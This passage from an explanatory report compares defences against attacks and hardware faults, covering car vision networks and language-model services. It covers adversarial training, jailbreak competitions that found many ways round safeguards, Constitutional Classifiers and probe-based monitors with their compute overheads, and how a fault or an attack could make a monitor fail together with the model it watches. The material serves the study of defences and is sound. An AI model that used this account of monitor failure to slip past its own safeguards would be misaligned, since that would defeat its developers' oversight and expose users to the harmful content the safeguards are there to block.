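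With error-correcting memory, a bit flip in the compressed network could be 75 times as harmful as assumed, and memory faults would still contribute less than 1 FIT. So for this part of the decision, the carmaker would learn more from testing the input checks against a determined attacker than from measuring the network's sensitivity to memory faults more precisely.

### Language-model services

Providers of large language models can add defences outside the model more easily than carmakers can. A chat service can refuse a suspicious request, whereas a car still has to steer after it rejects a camera frame. The service also runs in a data centre, where an extra model doesn't have to fit into the memory of one small chip.

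Adversarial training is common for these models, but it doesn't stop determined attackers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls it "a standard but flawed defense" and cites a competition in which entrants found over 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 deployed AI systems. It also reports that developers' efforts to make models more robust have greatly increased the work needed to break them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers increasingly combine models trained for safety with filters on inputs and outputs.

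*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from Claude's developer, Anthropic, estimates the overhead of such filters. Its classifiers are language models trained to recognize forbidden content in users' requests and the model's answers. Based on the number of tokens each classifier reads and writes in a typical exchange, the estimated inference overhead was 23.7%. The output classifier reads the answer and produces only a score, so it avoids the extra tokens a classifier would need to write out its reasoning before deciding.

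*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reduces computation by checking exchanges in two stages. First, a linear probe monitors every exchange while the main model is writing. The probe calculates a weighted sum of the model's activations, which adds very little work because the model has already computed them. The second stage is a separate classifier based on a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

The production version uses 3.5% as much computation as the previous generation of classifiers. If the previous generation had the 23.7% overhead published in 2025, the new version adds about 0.8% to the main model's computation. It refused 0.05% of requests in real use. Testers found no single method that made the guarded model answer all eight of their forbidden questions with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model.

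Adversarial training adds computation during training, whereas classifiers add it while the service runs. If one round of adversarial training takes as much computation as running the service for a month, classifiers with an overhead of 23.7% would use the same amount in about four months, and classifiers with an overhead of 0.8% would use it in about ten years. When a new attack appears, the provider can also retrain a small classifier without changing the main model, which might lose accuracy on ordinary requests if it were retrained.

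Separate classifiers leave the main model's weights unchanged, so they avoid any extra sensitivity to hardware faults that adversarial training might cause. But faults can also affect the classifiers' own weights and operations. A linear probe also depends on the main model's activations, so one fault could both corrupt an answer and keep the probe from detecting the problem. NIST similarly warns that, under attack, detection systems can fail on the same inputs as the models they monitor. A classifier built from a related model may be especially prone to this.

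Providers have few comparable figures for choosing defences. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) examined defences for AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks). Of the papers it classified by how they report costs, only 18 (19.6%) gave figures for security, delay, usefulness and cost together. The survey advises against ranking the defences even on the published figures, because researchers tested them on different tasks.
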